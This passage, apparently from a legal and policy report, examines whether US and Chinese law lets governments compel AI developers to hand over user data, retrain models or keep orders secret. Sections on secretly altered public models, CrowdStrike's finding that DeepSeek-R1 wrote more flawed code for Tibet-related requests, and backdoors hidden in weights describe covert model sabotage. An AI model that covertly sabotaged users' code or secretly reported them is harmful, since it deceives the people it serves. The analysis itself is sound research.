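The government could rely on either Title I power to remove the limits. Under the priorities power, a supplier can refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, although Commerce can override that rule. The ban on discriminating against rated orders wouldn't help the government much against limits that apply to every customer. The allocations power looks more promising, since the president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks fit. Rozenshtein finds that this broad language arguably favours the government, though he agrees with the legal researcher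 Charlie Bullock that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". The advantage looks slight, because a clause against mass surveillance doesn't create a shortage, and Commerce's own regulations reserve allocations for cases where supplies are too short for priorities to work or where priorities would severely disrupt the civilian economy.

Even if the government won and the contract terms no longer applied, the model might still refuse some of the government's requests, because developers also train their models to refuse certain requests. The government might then demand a retrained model.

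The government's best textual argument for compelling retraining is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. The developer could answer that a retrained model is a new product, and that it doesn't offer to remove its models' safeguards as a service. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on a much more general statute, so the government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act. But he thinks judges might still balk at making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

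Forced retraining also raises a First Amendment question. If a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, an order to remove a model's objections to autonomous weapons would force the company to express values it rejects. The opposing view is that training mostly determines how a product works, and the government can regulate products. The courts have not settled this. The First Amendment objection is weaker against an order that changes only the contract, because the model would still give the same answers.

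The Act contains one explicit limit based on how the government would use a product. Under section 104, officials cannot use Title I to compel help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president or a cabinet-level designee authorises it. A developer could cite this limit if an agency wanted a model to design toxins, but the government could also cite it as evidence that Congress knew how to restrict particular uses and chose not to restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons.

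Bullock expects that a developer that received a formal order would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can grant one within days.

These arguments all assume that the government wants a model for its own use. The Act fits a secret change to a public model much less well, because the priorities power works through contracts for goods and services. To make a developer's public model write insecure code for certain users, the government would have to describe the sabotage as a service it was buying.

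The Act is also a poor way to get user records or conversations. The information power is for administering the Act, and a separate federal law generally requires a warrant before a communications provider gives the government the contents of a customer's messages. The government could more plausibly use the Act to make a developer withhold a model from other customers, since the allocation power covers who gets what. But cutting off the civilian market would require the finding of scarcity. A developer can copy a model freely, so the government would have a stronger case that the chips that run it are scarce.

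### How a rated order could be kept secret

The Defense Production Act imposes no general secrecy requirement on the companies it compels, so a developer could publish an ordinary rated order as soon as it received it. Neither Title I nor the regulations on rated orders forbid a company to reveal that it has received one. The confidentiality rule in section 705(d) protects information the government has collected, such as a company's trade secrets, and doesn't naturally cover orders the government issues.

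Rated orders also leave traces. Companies must keep records of them for three years, and suppliers further down the chain see the rating on their own orders. An interagency committee must report every year on the use of Title I. In Congress, the banking committees oversee the Act rather than the intelligence committees. The government would have to rely on other rules to keep an order secret.

The government could classify the order. Officials can classify information if the government produces or controls it and its disclosure could damage national security. An order written by the Pentagon would meet the first condition. However, officials normally can't show a classified order to anyone without a security clearance, so someone at the company would need one. Developers that do classified defence work already have cleared employees. These employees sign non-disclosure agreements that can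 bind them for life, and leaking may be a crime. The classification rules forbid officials to use secrecy to hide lawbreaking, but the executive branch largely enforces those rules itself.

A rated order is also a contract, so it can include secrecy terms. A classified contract comes with a document that lists what the contractor must protect, which may include the customer's identity. Many unclassified defence contracts forbid the contractor to release information about the work without approval. Breaking such a clause isn't normally a crime, but a developer that does so could lose the contract and future government business. A developer might try to refuse the order by arguing that it doesn't usually accept such terms, but this would be unconvincing if it signs confidentiality agreements with corporate customers.

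Clearances also limit who inside the company knows about secret work. A small cleared team could adapt a model for a classified government network while the developer's safety researchers and most of its board knew nothing. Industrial security rules require the senior manager and the security officer to hold clearances, so somebody in charge would probably know. A change to the public model would be harder to hide, because employees without clearances also train, test and monitor it and might notice something odd.

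The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is much narrower. If a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent commissioner must order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it, and wilful disclosure can lead to two years in prison. A secrecy order could conceal a training technique that a developer invented to fill a rated order and then tried to patent. It would not stop the developer from revealing the rated order, and most developers could avoid a secrecy order by keeping the technique as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

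Classification takes more preparation than the gag on a national security letter, which an FBI official can impose with a certification. But classification can hide more, including what the government later did with the model. A company that objects to the gag can make the FBI justify it to a judge within 30 days, but there is no equivalent procedure for classification.

### The Act's expiry and the proposal to narrow it

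Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) identifies two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress extended the Act to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September.

A stopgap spending law kept the Act from lapsing again in September by moving its expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to the law's text in the Congressional Record (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported that the Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that the president signed it into law in early September. Title I was therefore still in force on 5 December, with six days left unless Congress extended it again.

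Four sections are permanent: the limits on price controls and on chemical and biological weapons work, the liability shield, the rules for voluntary agreements between companies and the government, and the review of foreign investments. If the rest expired, the president could not issue new orders under Title I, but companies would still be protected from liability for having obeyed earlier ones. The Military Selective Service Act could partly replace Title I for the Pentagon, because it lets the president place compulsory orders for "articles or materials" for the armed forces, a power with no expiry date. It is doubtful whether a model that runs on the developer's own servers counts as either.

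A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the president use the priorities power only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The September stopgap changed only the Act's expiry date.

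The bill would probably do little to restrain a determined president, who can declare a national emergency with a signature and already has dozens in force. The bill might do more to reduce secrecy, because the law on national emergencies requires the president to publish each declaration. Outsiders would then know which emergency an order was supposed to address, though not which developer had received it or what it had to supply.

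## What Chinese law says: the National Intelligence Law and related statutes

China's main law on helping the intelligence services is much shorter and vaguer than the US statutes. The standing committee of the national legislature adopted the National Intelligence Law, which has 32 articles, on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. The 2018 amendment changed nothing for companies. Legislators appear to have only updated a list of ministries that help resettle people who have served the intelligence services, judging by the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) and the Henan Provincial Government's copy of the amended Chinese text, *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2020). JETRO's Japanese translation, *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), updated in March 2026, still gives the 2018 version.

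### The operative articles

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in Murray Scot Tanner's translation (*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, 2017). They must also keep any intelligence secrets they learn. In return, the state promises to protect those who help.

Article 14 lets intelligence agencies call on any organisation or citizen for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. These agencies include the state security organs, the police and military intelligence. Translators disagree about how forceful the wording is. Tanner writes that agencies "may demand" help, the legal website China Justice Observer (2020) has "may require", and others prefer "may request". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, is usually firmer than the English "request", which makes refusal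 sound like an option.

Article 16 also lets officers with approval and identification enter restricted premises, question people, and read or take files and other materials, which would easily include chat logs. Under Article 17, they can requisition an organisation's communications equipment and buildings, possibly including a developer's server room, or use them ahead of others, as long as they return the property and pay.

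Some articles protect the people and companies who receive these demands. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights, and safeguard the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officials from exceeding their powers or leaking trade secrets and personal information.

Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work faces a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or the agency can suggest that their employer discipline them. Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. Serious cases go to the criminal courts. Under China's Criminal Law, obstructing security officers without violence can lead to up to three years in prison if the consequences are serious. Leaking state secrets can lead to up to seven years, and passing them to someone abroad can lead to life imprisonment.

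The law does not require agencies to put demands in writing or to publish how many they make. It sets no end date for the duty of secrecy and does not list people whom the company may tell, such as its lawyers. Article 27 lets anyone report abuses to the "relevant organs", which must investigate and reply, but it does not mention a court. Under Article 26, the agencies supervise their own staff. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, nobody outside the Central Military Commission directs military intelligence, so it is even further from outside control.

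A Chinese developer might be asked for help in a meeting and receive nothing in writing, whereas an American company that receives a national security letter can ask a judge to review it. The lack of a document would also leave less evidence for a future whistleblower or historian to find.

### Whether a company could refuse

Tanner bases his broad reading of the National Intelligence Law on a comparison with the Counter-Espionage Law of 2014, which mainly required people to help stop foreign spies. The later law requires them to help with China's own intelligence-gathering, which he calls a shift from defence to offence. It gives them no right to refuse. It doesn't define "intelligence", and it links intelligence work to a concept of national security that includes the economy, technology and culture. It doesn't define "obstruction" either, so an engineer who merely declined to help could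 not be sure that refusing was legal.

Tanner found that a May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who must help, and that legislators dropped the word before passing the law. He doubts that this protects companies much, because the law still covers "organisations" and officials can approach employees individually as citizens.

The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, adopted the broad reading when it barred federal subsidies for equipment from Huawei, the Chinese network manufacturer. Its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) found no apparent limit on the type of help Article 7 can require. The FCC argued that the wording is vague where a limited power would need to be specific. However, it had to decide only whether Huawei posed a risk, so it did not need to show that China had ever used the law against the company.

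Huawei's defence relied on the words "according to law". On this reading, Article 7 gives officials no new power, so they need authority from another provision for any particular demand and must respect the company's lawful interests under Article 8. Huawei submitted a 37-page opinion to this effect from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun in May 2018. According to the summary in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019), the opinion argued that no Chinese law lets officials demand a backdoor and that the National Intelligence Law does not bind Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese vice-minister also said that Beijing asks companies to obey local law when they operate abroad.

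Another defence of the law is that it covers only defensive work. The Diplomat (2019) quoted the Chinese law professor Gu Bin, who wrote that intelligence work "must be defensive in nature". Article 11 partly supports this, since it requires agencies to collect information on foreign-linked acts that endanger China. But Article 10 lets agencies work abroad, and Article 2 also gives them the tasks of informing major state decisions and protecting economic development. A foreign company's negotiating plans could be useful for those tasks even if the company posed no threat.

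Huawei's position has some independent support. Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, submitted a statement that largely agreed with it. A review by the London firm Clifford Chance carries less weight because, according to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, it contained a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies.

Other lawyers thought the opinion avoided the main problem. Lester Ross, a partner at an American firm in Beijing, told Yang that the argument about backdoors was "disingenuous" because it left open how Huawei had to cooperate. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, said Huawei could not refuse to hand over data when national security required it. Huawei's best textual point, that no statute mentions backdoors, could help an AI developer resist an order to retrain its model, but it would do little to protect users' conversations,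 which are data.

Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School who runs the site China Law Translate, defends the narrower reading but does not draw Huawei's conclusion from it. In his 2024 essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*, he argues that foreign critics read too much into Article 7, which states a general duty inside a law that also limits the intelligence agencies. But he thinks a better-drafted law would not make Chinese companies much safer to deal with, because they would still lack a dependable way to enforce its limits against the state.

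Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, goes further. In a response to Zhong Lun, partly reproduced in the blog post *Huawei* (2019), he argues that officials can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecution. He calls China "a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power". On this view, even someone who read Article 7 perfectly could not predict from it what happens when an official contacts a company. Clarke also told Wccftech that Chinese courts are "an arm of the state" (*US Legal Expert*, 2019). The FCC made a similar point by quoting China's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, who had told courts to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

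Clarke's argument explains why there is no case law to settle the dispute. A partner at a Chinese firm told Yang that China "does not have such a litigation path", and Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request other than by leaving the country. Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare anyway, so a lack of precedent is normal. The lack of case law is consistent with both explanations.

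Still, the power to compel help doesn't guarantee immediate compliance. In September 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. That was a commercial dispute, and defying the Ministry of State Security would be much more dangerous. But the refusal suggests that large Chinese companies sometimes stall or bargain.

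Clarke and Daum seem right that the wording of Article 7 is a poor guide to what the state can obtain. The wording matters more for secrecy, because it gives every employee who learns of a demand a legal reason to keep quiet.

### Laws that reach AI companies more directly

Several other statutes are more specific about which companies they cover or what help they require. The Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", which plainly includes companies that run chatbots. They must give technical support and assistance to police and state security organs protecting national security or investigating crimes. As passed in 2016, the law set fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000) for companies that refuse. Tanner considered it more burdensome for companies than the National Intelligence Law because it gives officials more specific access to corporate networks, data and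 proprietary code. An amended version took effect in January 2026. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University, the most notable additions concern state support for AI, including its use in cybersecurity.

The Data Security Law of 2021 is the clearest basis for demanding user data. Under Article 35, police and state security organs that need data for national security or a criminal investigation must go through "strict" approval procedures, and organisations must then cooperate. The state grants this approval itself, and the law doesn't require a judge's consent. China Leadership Monitor notes that the law gives little detail on how to carry it out. Article 36 bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official permission. A Chinese developer could therefore break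 Chinese law by answering a foreign investigator's questions about its logs.

Under the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law, as China Justice Observer summarises it, people and organisations "may not refuse" to provide information when state security organs investigate espionage. The 2023 revision kept that rule and widened the definition of espionage. According to China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the definition now covers illegally obtaining or providing any "document, data, material or article" related to national security, as well as state secrets and intelligence. An employee who told a foreign researcher how a state agency used a model could be accused of espionage as well as leaking.

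This law also affects foreign developers with staff in China. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in a bulletin (NCSC, 2023) that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals working for American firms in China to assist Chinese intelligence services. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws* argues that the duty follows citizens and companies across borders. This claim concerns legal obligation and is not evidence that any particular employee abroad has helped.

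Article 18 of the Counterterrorism Law of 2015 comes closest to requiring engineering work. Telecoms operators and internet service providers must supply "technical interfaces", decryption and "other technical support" to authorities preventing or investigating terrorism. An earlier draft would have made companies build these interfaces into their systems in advance and register their encryption with the state. Legislators dropped those requirements, which gives a company some basis for arguing that the final law does not authorize standing backdoors. Yet "other technical support" is broad. A model that secretly reports suspicious users to the police would be easier to justify under this article than one that sabotages their code.

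The state secrets rules determine how long a demand stays hidden. China last revised its State Secrets Law in 2024 (Carlsson, *Kinas underrättelselag*, 2025). Officials can normally classify information at the highest level for up to 30 years, and they can extend that period. The penalty in the National Intelligence Law covers only leaks of state secrets, but an employee may not know whether an agency has classified a demand, and most people would probably assume that it has.

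China also changes AI models through public rules. Under rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, services offered to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion. During inspections, developers must explain their training data and algorithms to regulators. Because the rules are public, a user can know that a model has had political training without knowing every topic it covers. But the rules also give a developer a legitimate reason to have staff who adjust political answers on official instructions, and a secret instruction could go through the same staff.

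The statutes support some of the six kinds of demand much better than others.

| Demand | Most relevant Chinese laws | Strength of the legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| User records | Data Security Law, Counter-Espionage Law | Strong |
| User conversations | The same laws, plus Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law | Strong |
| Priority access to a model | Article 17 of the National Intelligence Law | Plausible for equipment and premises, unclear for the model itself |
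| Access without the developer's usage limits | Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law | Plausible if an agency says it is necessary |
| A changed model | Generative AI rules, Counterterrorism Law, Article 14 | Strong for public political rules, disputed for hidden changes |
| Withholding a model from others | None of these laws directly | Weak, though export controls could do it |

The ratings describe the texts alone. If Clarke is right, an agency with a weak legal basis could still get its way.

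### Evidence that AI developers have cooperated

The most serious public allegation about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open models, comes from an unnamed American official. In June 2025 Reuters quoted the official as saying that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official also said that the company shared user information with Beijing's surveillance network, but published no evidence for this. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices. If the allegation is true, "willingly" suggests that the help was voluntary and would not have needed an order under Article 14.

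The evidence against Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business, has a similar weakness. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, noted that the White House had reportedly accused the company in November 2025 of providing computing to the Chinese military. Alibaba called the claims false. The US Commerce Department had already restricted exports to another developer, Zhipu AI, in January 2025, saying it helped modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. American officials may have good intelligence for these claims, but outsiders cannot check their evidence, and the officials also had a policy interest in restricting Chinese AI companies.

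Procurement records are better evidence that the Chinese military uses these models. The official who spoke to Reuters said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in purchasing records linked to the military and the defence industry. Reuters could not verify that count, but in October 2025 it reported on tenders and patents describing military systems built with DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models for free, though, so an army laboratory can build on one without contacting the company. The official said DeepSeek's support went beyond this, which procurement records cannot easily confirm.

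DeepSeek's privacy policy shows what data the state could reach. In early 2025 it said that the company stored users' data on servers in China and could share it with public authorities to comply with the law. Many American companies reserve a similar right. South Korea's privacy regulator examined the service and found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to a company owned by ByteDance without the users' consent. DeepSeek said that it had done so to improve security and had stopped.

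In the Korean case, the regulator could establish from outside that prompts went to an undisclosed recipient in China, but it had no comparable way to find out whether an intelligence officer later asked either company for a copy of them.

This evidence includes no demand made under the National Intelligence Law. There is a strong case that Chinese AI developers could be made to hand over user data, and a good case that the military uses their models. The public evidence that an agency has secretly compelled one of them to do anything is much weaker.

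### What downloadable weights reveal

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, test it as often as they like, and examine its internal workings. The developer cannot see the tests or change that copy. If it gave investigators a clean version and everyone else a corrupted one, somebody might compare the files.

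Researchers have used this access to find behaviour that matters for security. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike published tests in which it asked a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 to write code. The code had serious flaws about 19% of the time when the request mentioned nothing politically sensitive, and about 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

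That resembles the secret sabotage that a state might order, but CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planned it. The firm suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have accidentally taught it to associate certain topics with bad behaviour. Testing the weights revealed the pattern but not its cause. Investigators would need the training data, the company's internal messages or a witness to tell whether it was ordered or accidental.

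Weights are also much harder to read than ordinary software because they consist of billions of numbers. Testers with a complete copy can still miss a backdoor or a hidden loyalty.

The hosted service is also hard for outsiders to inspect. When people use DeepSeek's app, the company can add instructions, filter answers or run a different version of the model. WIRED reported in January 2025 that the app censored some answers that the model gave elsewhere, although the downloaded model had political biases of its own. Outsiders can compare the hosted service's answers with those of the published weights. A difference might come from tampering, but it could equally come from a routine update or a content filter.

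Open weights also change what a state would need to ask for. A Chinese agency that wants a model without usage limits can download one and retrain it to remove the refusals, so it may not have to make a demand that anyone could discover. Withholding a model from foreigners becomes impractical once they have copies. Access to user data, however, depends on who runs the servers. An American firm that hosts a Chinese model on its own computers can keep its customers' conversations from the developer, but those conversations then become subject to US surveillance law.

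## What courts have ruled on secrecy and forced technical help

No court has published a ruling on a secret national security order to an AI developer. The closest rulings involve telephone companies, email services, a social network and Apple. All are American, since Chinese companies have no practical way to take the security services to court. American judges have mostly let the government stop companies from disclosing its orders, but they have disagreed much more about how much work it can make a company do.

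### Gags on individual demands

An internet company suing as "John Doe" challenged the gags in national security letters. In *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey (Doe V)*, Judge Jon Newman (2008) held for the federal appeals court in New York that two rules governing these gags violated the First Amendment. One required a company that objected to a gag to start the court case itself. Under the other, if a senior official certified that disclosure might endanger national security, judges had to treat the certification as "conclusive" unless the official had acted in bad faith. Newman wrote that deferring to officials that much would reduce strict scrutiny to "no scrutiny" in all but the rarest cases.

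The government had complained that it could not go to court over every gag. Newman replied that it would need to do so only when a company objected, and that perhaps three recipients had challenged a gag. He suggested giving the company 10 days to object, the government 30 days to apply to a judge, and the judge 60 days to decide. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to intervene before its deadline, according to NYCLU's *Obama Administration Will Not Ask Supreme Court To Take Up National Security*. In 2015 Congress added a similar procedure to the statute.

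The decision required the government to explain its gag orders, but it did not free many companies to talk. Newman expected that a reasonable likelihood of harm would "virtually always" outweigh a company's interest in discussing something as limited as the receipt of one letter. A developer ordered to retrain a public model could argue that its gag order conceals something much more significant, so a court should weigh the interests differently.

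The appeals court for California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, upheld the amended law in 2017. The case concerned five letters the FBI sent to the phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare. Judge Sandra Ikuta's amended opinion, *In re National Security Letter* (2022), applied strict scrutiny and found that the gags passed, in part because the FBI had to consider each recipient individually and show some reasonable likelihood of harm. A judge would also review the gag promptly if the company asked.

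The trial judge did lift two of the gags on CREDO, finding the government's justification insufficient, and the government dropped its appeal. The FBI also relaxed two of the other gags after closing the investigations, though CREDO still could not say whose account the FBI had asked about. The digital rights group EFF, which represented both companies, described a years-long battle "conducted largely under seal and in secret".

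A company that challenges a gag order usually has to hand over the data in the meantime. In January 2023 prosecutors served Twitter (now X) with a criminal warrant for Donald Trump's account and a temporary gag order. Twitter wanted a ruling on the gag order before it handed over the data. The trial judge fined it $350,000 for missing the deadline by about two days, and the appeals court in Washington upheld both the fine and the gag order. JURIST's *US Supreme Court denies X appeal challenging constitutionality of nondisclosure order* (2024) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. An AI developer could therefore have to comply with an agency's demand before winning the right to speak about it.

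### Publishing exact numbers

In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a two-page draft report that it wanted to publish. The draft gave the exact number of national security demands Twitter had received in six months, including "zero" if there were none. Twitter also proposed narrow ranges, such as 1–24, as an alternative. The FBI refused, although it was willing to let Twitter say that the demands affected only "an infinitesimally small percentage" of its users.

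The trial judge first found that the government's evidence did not justify the redactions, and she ordered the government to process security clearances for two of Twitter's outside lawyers. One of them passed his background check, but the FBI still would not show him the classified evidence because it said he had no "need to know" it. After the government submitted a more detailed secret declaration, the judge decided that the redactions were justified. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, the appeals court agreed and held that Twitter's lawyers had no constitutional right to see the evidence. One of the appeals judges, Lawrence VanDyke, thought the unclassified evidence was enough by itself. EFF called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference to classification and national security".

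The two appeals courts also disagree about how much protection a company should get before the government silences it. In New York, the government argued that the usual safeguards against censorship should not apply because a company learns of a letter only by taking part in a government investigation. Newman rejected this argument because the government forces the company to take part. In the Twitter case, the California court held that the full safeguards are not required for information a company receives in confidence through a legitimate government process. Twitter asked the Supreme Court to settle the point, but the court turned the case down on 8 January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*.

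The California ruling is a strong precedent for keeping the number of orders secret but a weaker one for hiding a changed model, because the number of orders comes entirely from the government's own process, while the developer's engineers would design and train the changed model. A developer could say it wanted to describe its own product. The government would probably answer that the developer could not do so without revealing the order.

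### Yahoo and the price of refusal

In 2007 the government sent Yahoo directives under the Protect America Act, a short-lived forerunner of Section 702, to help monitor customers believed to be abroad. Yahoo tried to refuse outright, mainly on behalf of its customers, because it thought the directives violated their Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2014).

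The FISA Court ordered Yahoo to comply on 25 April 2008. Yahoo appealed and asked the court to suspend the order during the appeal. On 9 May the court refused, and the government moved to hold Yahoo in contempt. Yahoo filed a report on its compliance five days later.

Yahoo's general counsel told PBS that the government had threatened a fine of $250,000 a day, and ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* adds that the fine would have doubled every week. If it had run from the contempt motion until the appeal ruling 15 weeks later, it would have reached about $57 billion, more than Microsoft had offered for the whole of Yahoo that February. Frontier AI developers are richer than Yahoo was, but none could ignore a fine that doubled every week.

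On 22 August the Court of Review accepted that Yahoo could assert its customers' rights, but ruled against it. The judges held that foreign intelligence is a "special need" that does not require a traditional warrant. They also found the surveillance reasonable because of its safeguards, including procedures for choosing targets and for limiting what agencies kept about Americans. Yahoo had to argue without seeing everything the government told the court. In 2014 its general counsel said parts of the record were still "unknown even to our team".

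### A service the law did not cover

A company whose name is still secret did better in 2022 by arguing about the statute instead of the Constitution. It accepted that Section 702 covered one of its services but denied that it covered another. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's opinion is *In re Petition to Set Aside or Modify Directive Issued to* (2022), a title that breaks off because the government blacked out the company's name.

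Judge Rudolph Contreras considered the disputed service by itself and decided that it did not let users send or receive communications. He also decided that the company fell outside the catch-all for "other" communication providers because it lacked the necessary access to messages. The government had said it needed the help to acquire "critical foreign intelligence". He replied that if it wanted broader powers, "its recourse is with Congress". The Court of Review affirmed his decision in 2023, and Congress widened the definition of a provider the following year.

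The new definition makes the ruling much less useful to an AI developer, but two passages still matter. Contreras wrote that a business that sells storage or processing only to particular types of customers would probably count under the catch-all. That would cover a developer that offers its most capable model only to selected firms. He also quoted an earlier order in which the court cautioned that it was not saying a provider could be made to give help unrelated to its [redacted]. The missing words probably refer to the company's communication service. If so, the secret court has recognised at least some limit on the kind of help a directive can require.

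### Lavabit's keys

Ladar Levison ran Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users, from Texas. In June 2013 a federal court ordered him to help the FBI record who was communicating with one account, but not what they wrote. Lavabit's encryption hid who was communicating, and Levison refused to defeat it. The government then obtained a warrant for the private keys that protected all of Lavabit's traffic, not just the one account's.

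Levison offered to write code that would collect only the target's information, for $2,000. Prosecutors rejected the offer, partly because he would not have delivered the data in real time. He then gave the FBI the keys as an 11-page printout in tiny type, which it could not practically use. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a digital copy. He produced it after two days and shut the service down.

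In 2014 the appeals court in Virginia upheld the contempt finding without deciding whether the government can demand such keys. Levison's main argument was that the surveillance statutes did not authorise the demand, but the judges refused to consider it because he had not properly raised it in the lower court. The ruling is therefore less useful as a precedent on forced technical help than as an example of why it is important to get a good lawyer early. The facts of the case are more worrying for an AI developer than the ruling, because the government may ask for access to the whole system if the developer cannot separate one user's data from everyone else's.

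### Making a company do new work

The Supreme Court's only major decision on forcing a company to help with an investigation is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business and had a court order to install pen registers, which record the numbers a telephone dials. It needed spare telephone lines to do this without alerting the suspects, but the company refused to lease any. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their own jurisdiction.

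The court ruled for the FBI and gave several reasons that later judges have treated as a test. The company was closely connected to the case, because the suspects were using its lines. The help was slight, and the government would pay for it. The company already used pen registers for its own purposes, such as checking bills. The FBI had no other practical way to carry out the surveillance. The company had no substantial interest in refusing, because it was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public.

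In 2003 a federal appeals court in California ruled, two to one, that the wiretap law did not let the FBI make a company completely disable a customer's service. The FBI wanted to listen to conversations in a car through its built-in emergency call system. The judges agreed that the law could require the system's operator to help. But the customer could not use the system to call for help while the FBI listened, and the law required "a minimum of interference" with the service. FISA contains almost the same phrase.

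The dispute over the San Bernardino iPhone went further, because the government wanted software that didn't exist. After a gunman and his wife killed 14 people in California in December 2015, the FBI found his locked work phone. Ten wrong passcode guesses might erase its contents. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to create a version of its operating system without that protection, so the FBI could try every code. The phone would run only software that Apple had signed, so nobody else could easily supply it.

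Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that leasing a telephone line is nothing like inventing a product that undermines the company's own security, and that Congress had considered giving the government this power but had not done so. The government answered that Apple writes software every day and had deliberately designed a phone that only it could unlock. Both arguments are reasonable under the 1977 test. The help was new and unwelcome but not very burdensome for a company of Apple's size, and at the time the FBI believed it had no alternative.

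No higher court chose between them. The day before the hearing, the government announced that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. In a Brooklyn drug case, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein had already refused to make Apple extract data from a different iPhone. He reasoned that the All Writs Act does not let a court give the government a power that Congress has considered and declined to grant. The government appealed, then withdrew when someone supplied the passcode. A magistrate judge's opinion binds no other court, so neither Apple case settled whether a court can make a company write new code.

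### Whether training a model is speech

Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment, because courts have treated computer code as speech and the government generally can't make people say things they don't believe. The government replied that the software would unlock a phone and express nothing. The best-known precedent, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), supports parts of both positions. The federal appeals court in New York held that code is speech but upheld a ban on publishing a program for copying DVDs, because the government can regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses.

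This distinction is hard to apply to an AI model, because its function is to produce sentences. Legal scholars disagree about whether those sentences are anyone's speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects them, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a developer does not communicate through a model's answers when it neither chooses them nor knows them in advance. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reached a similar conclusion about machine-learning algorithms in *Speech Certainty* (2025), arguing that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it.

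In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

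The Supreme Court has left the question open too. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority said that social media platforms make protected editorial choices when they select and arrange posts under their own rules. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might be different if a company handed those decisions to an AI model. A developer that writes detailed principles for its model and trains the model to follow them has a fairly good claim to be making editorial choices. The claim is weaker for behaviour that nobody at the company intended or can explain. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk also involves free speech, but it alleges retaliation, so it does not directly test whether the government can order a company to retrain a model.

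Salib's argument and Austin and Levy's may help the government less than they first appear to. Under both, answers that no human chose are unprotected. But if an agency orders a developer to give certain users a particular false answer, a human has chosen the message, and the developer can object to delivering it.

### An order to copy one user's conversations

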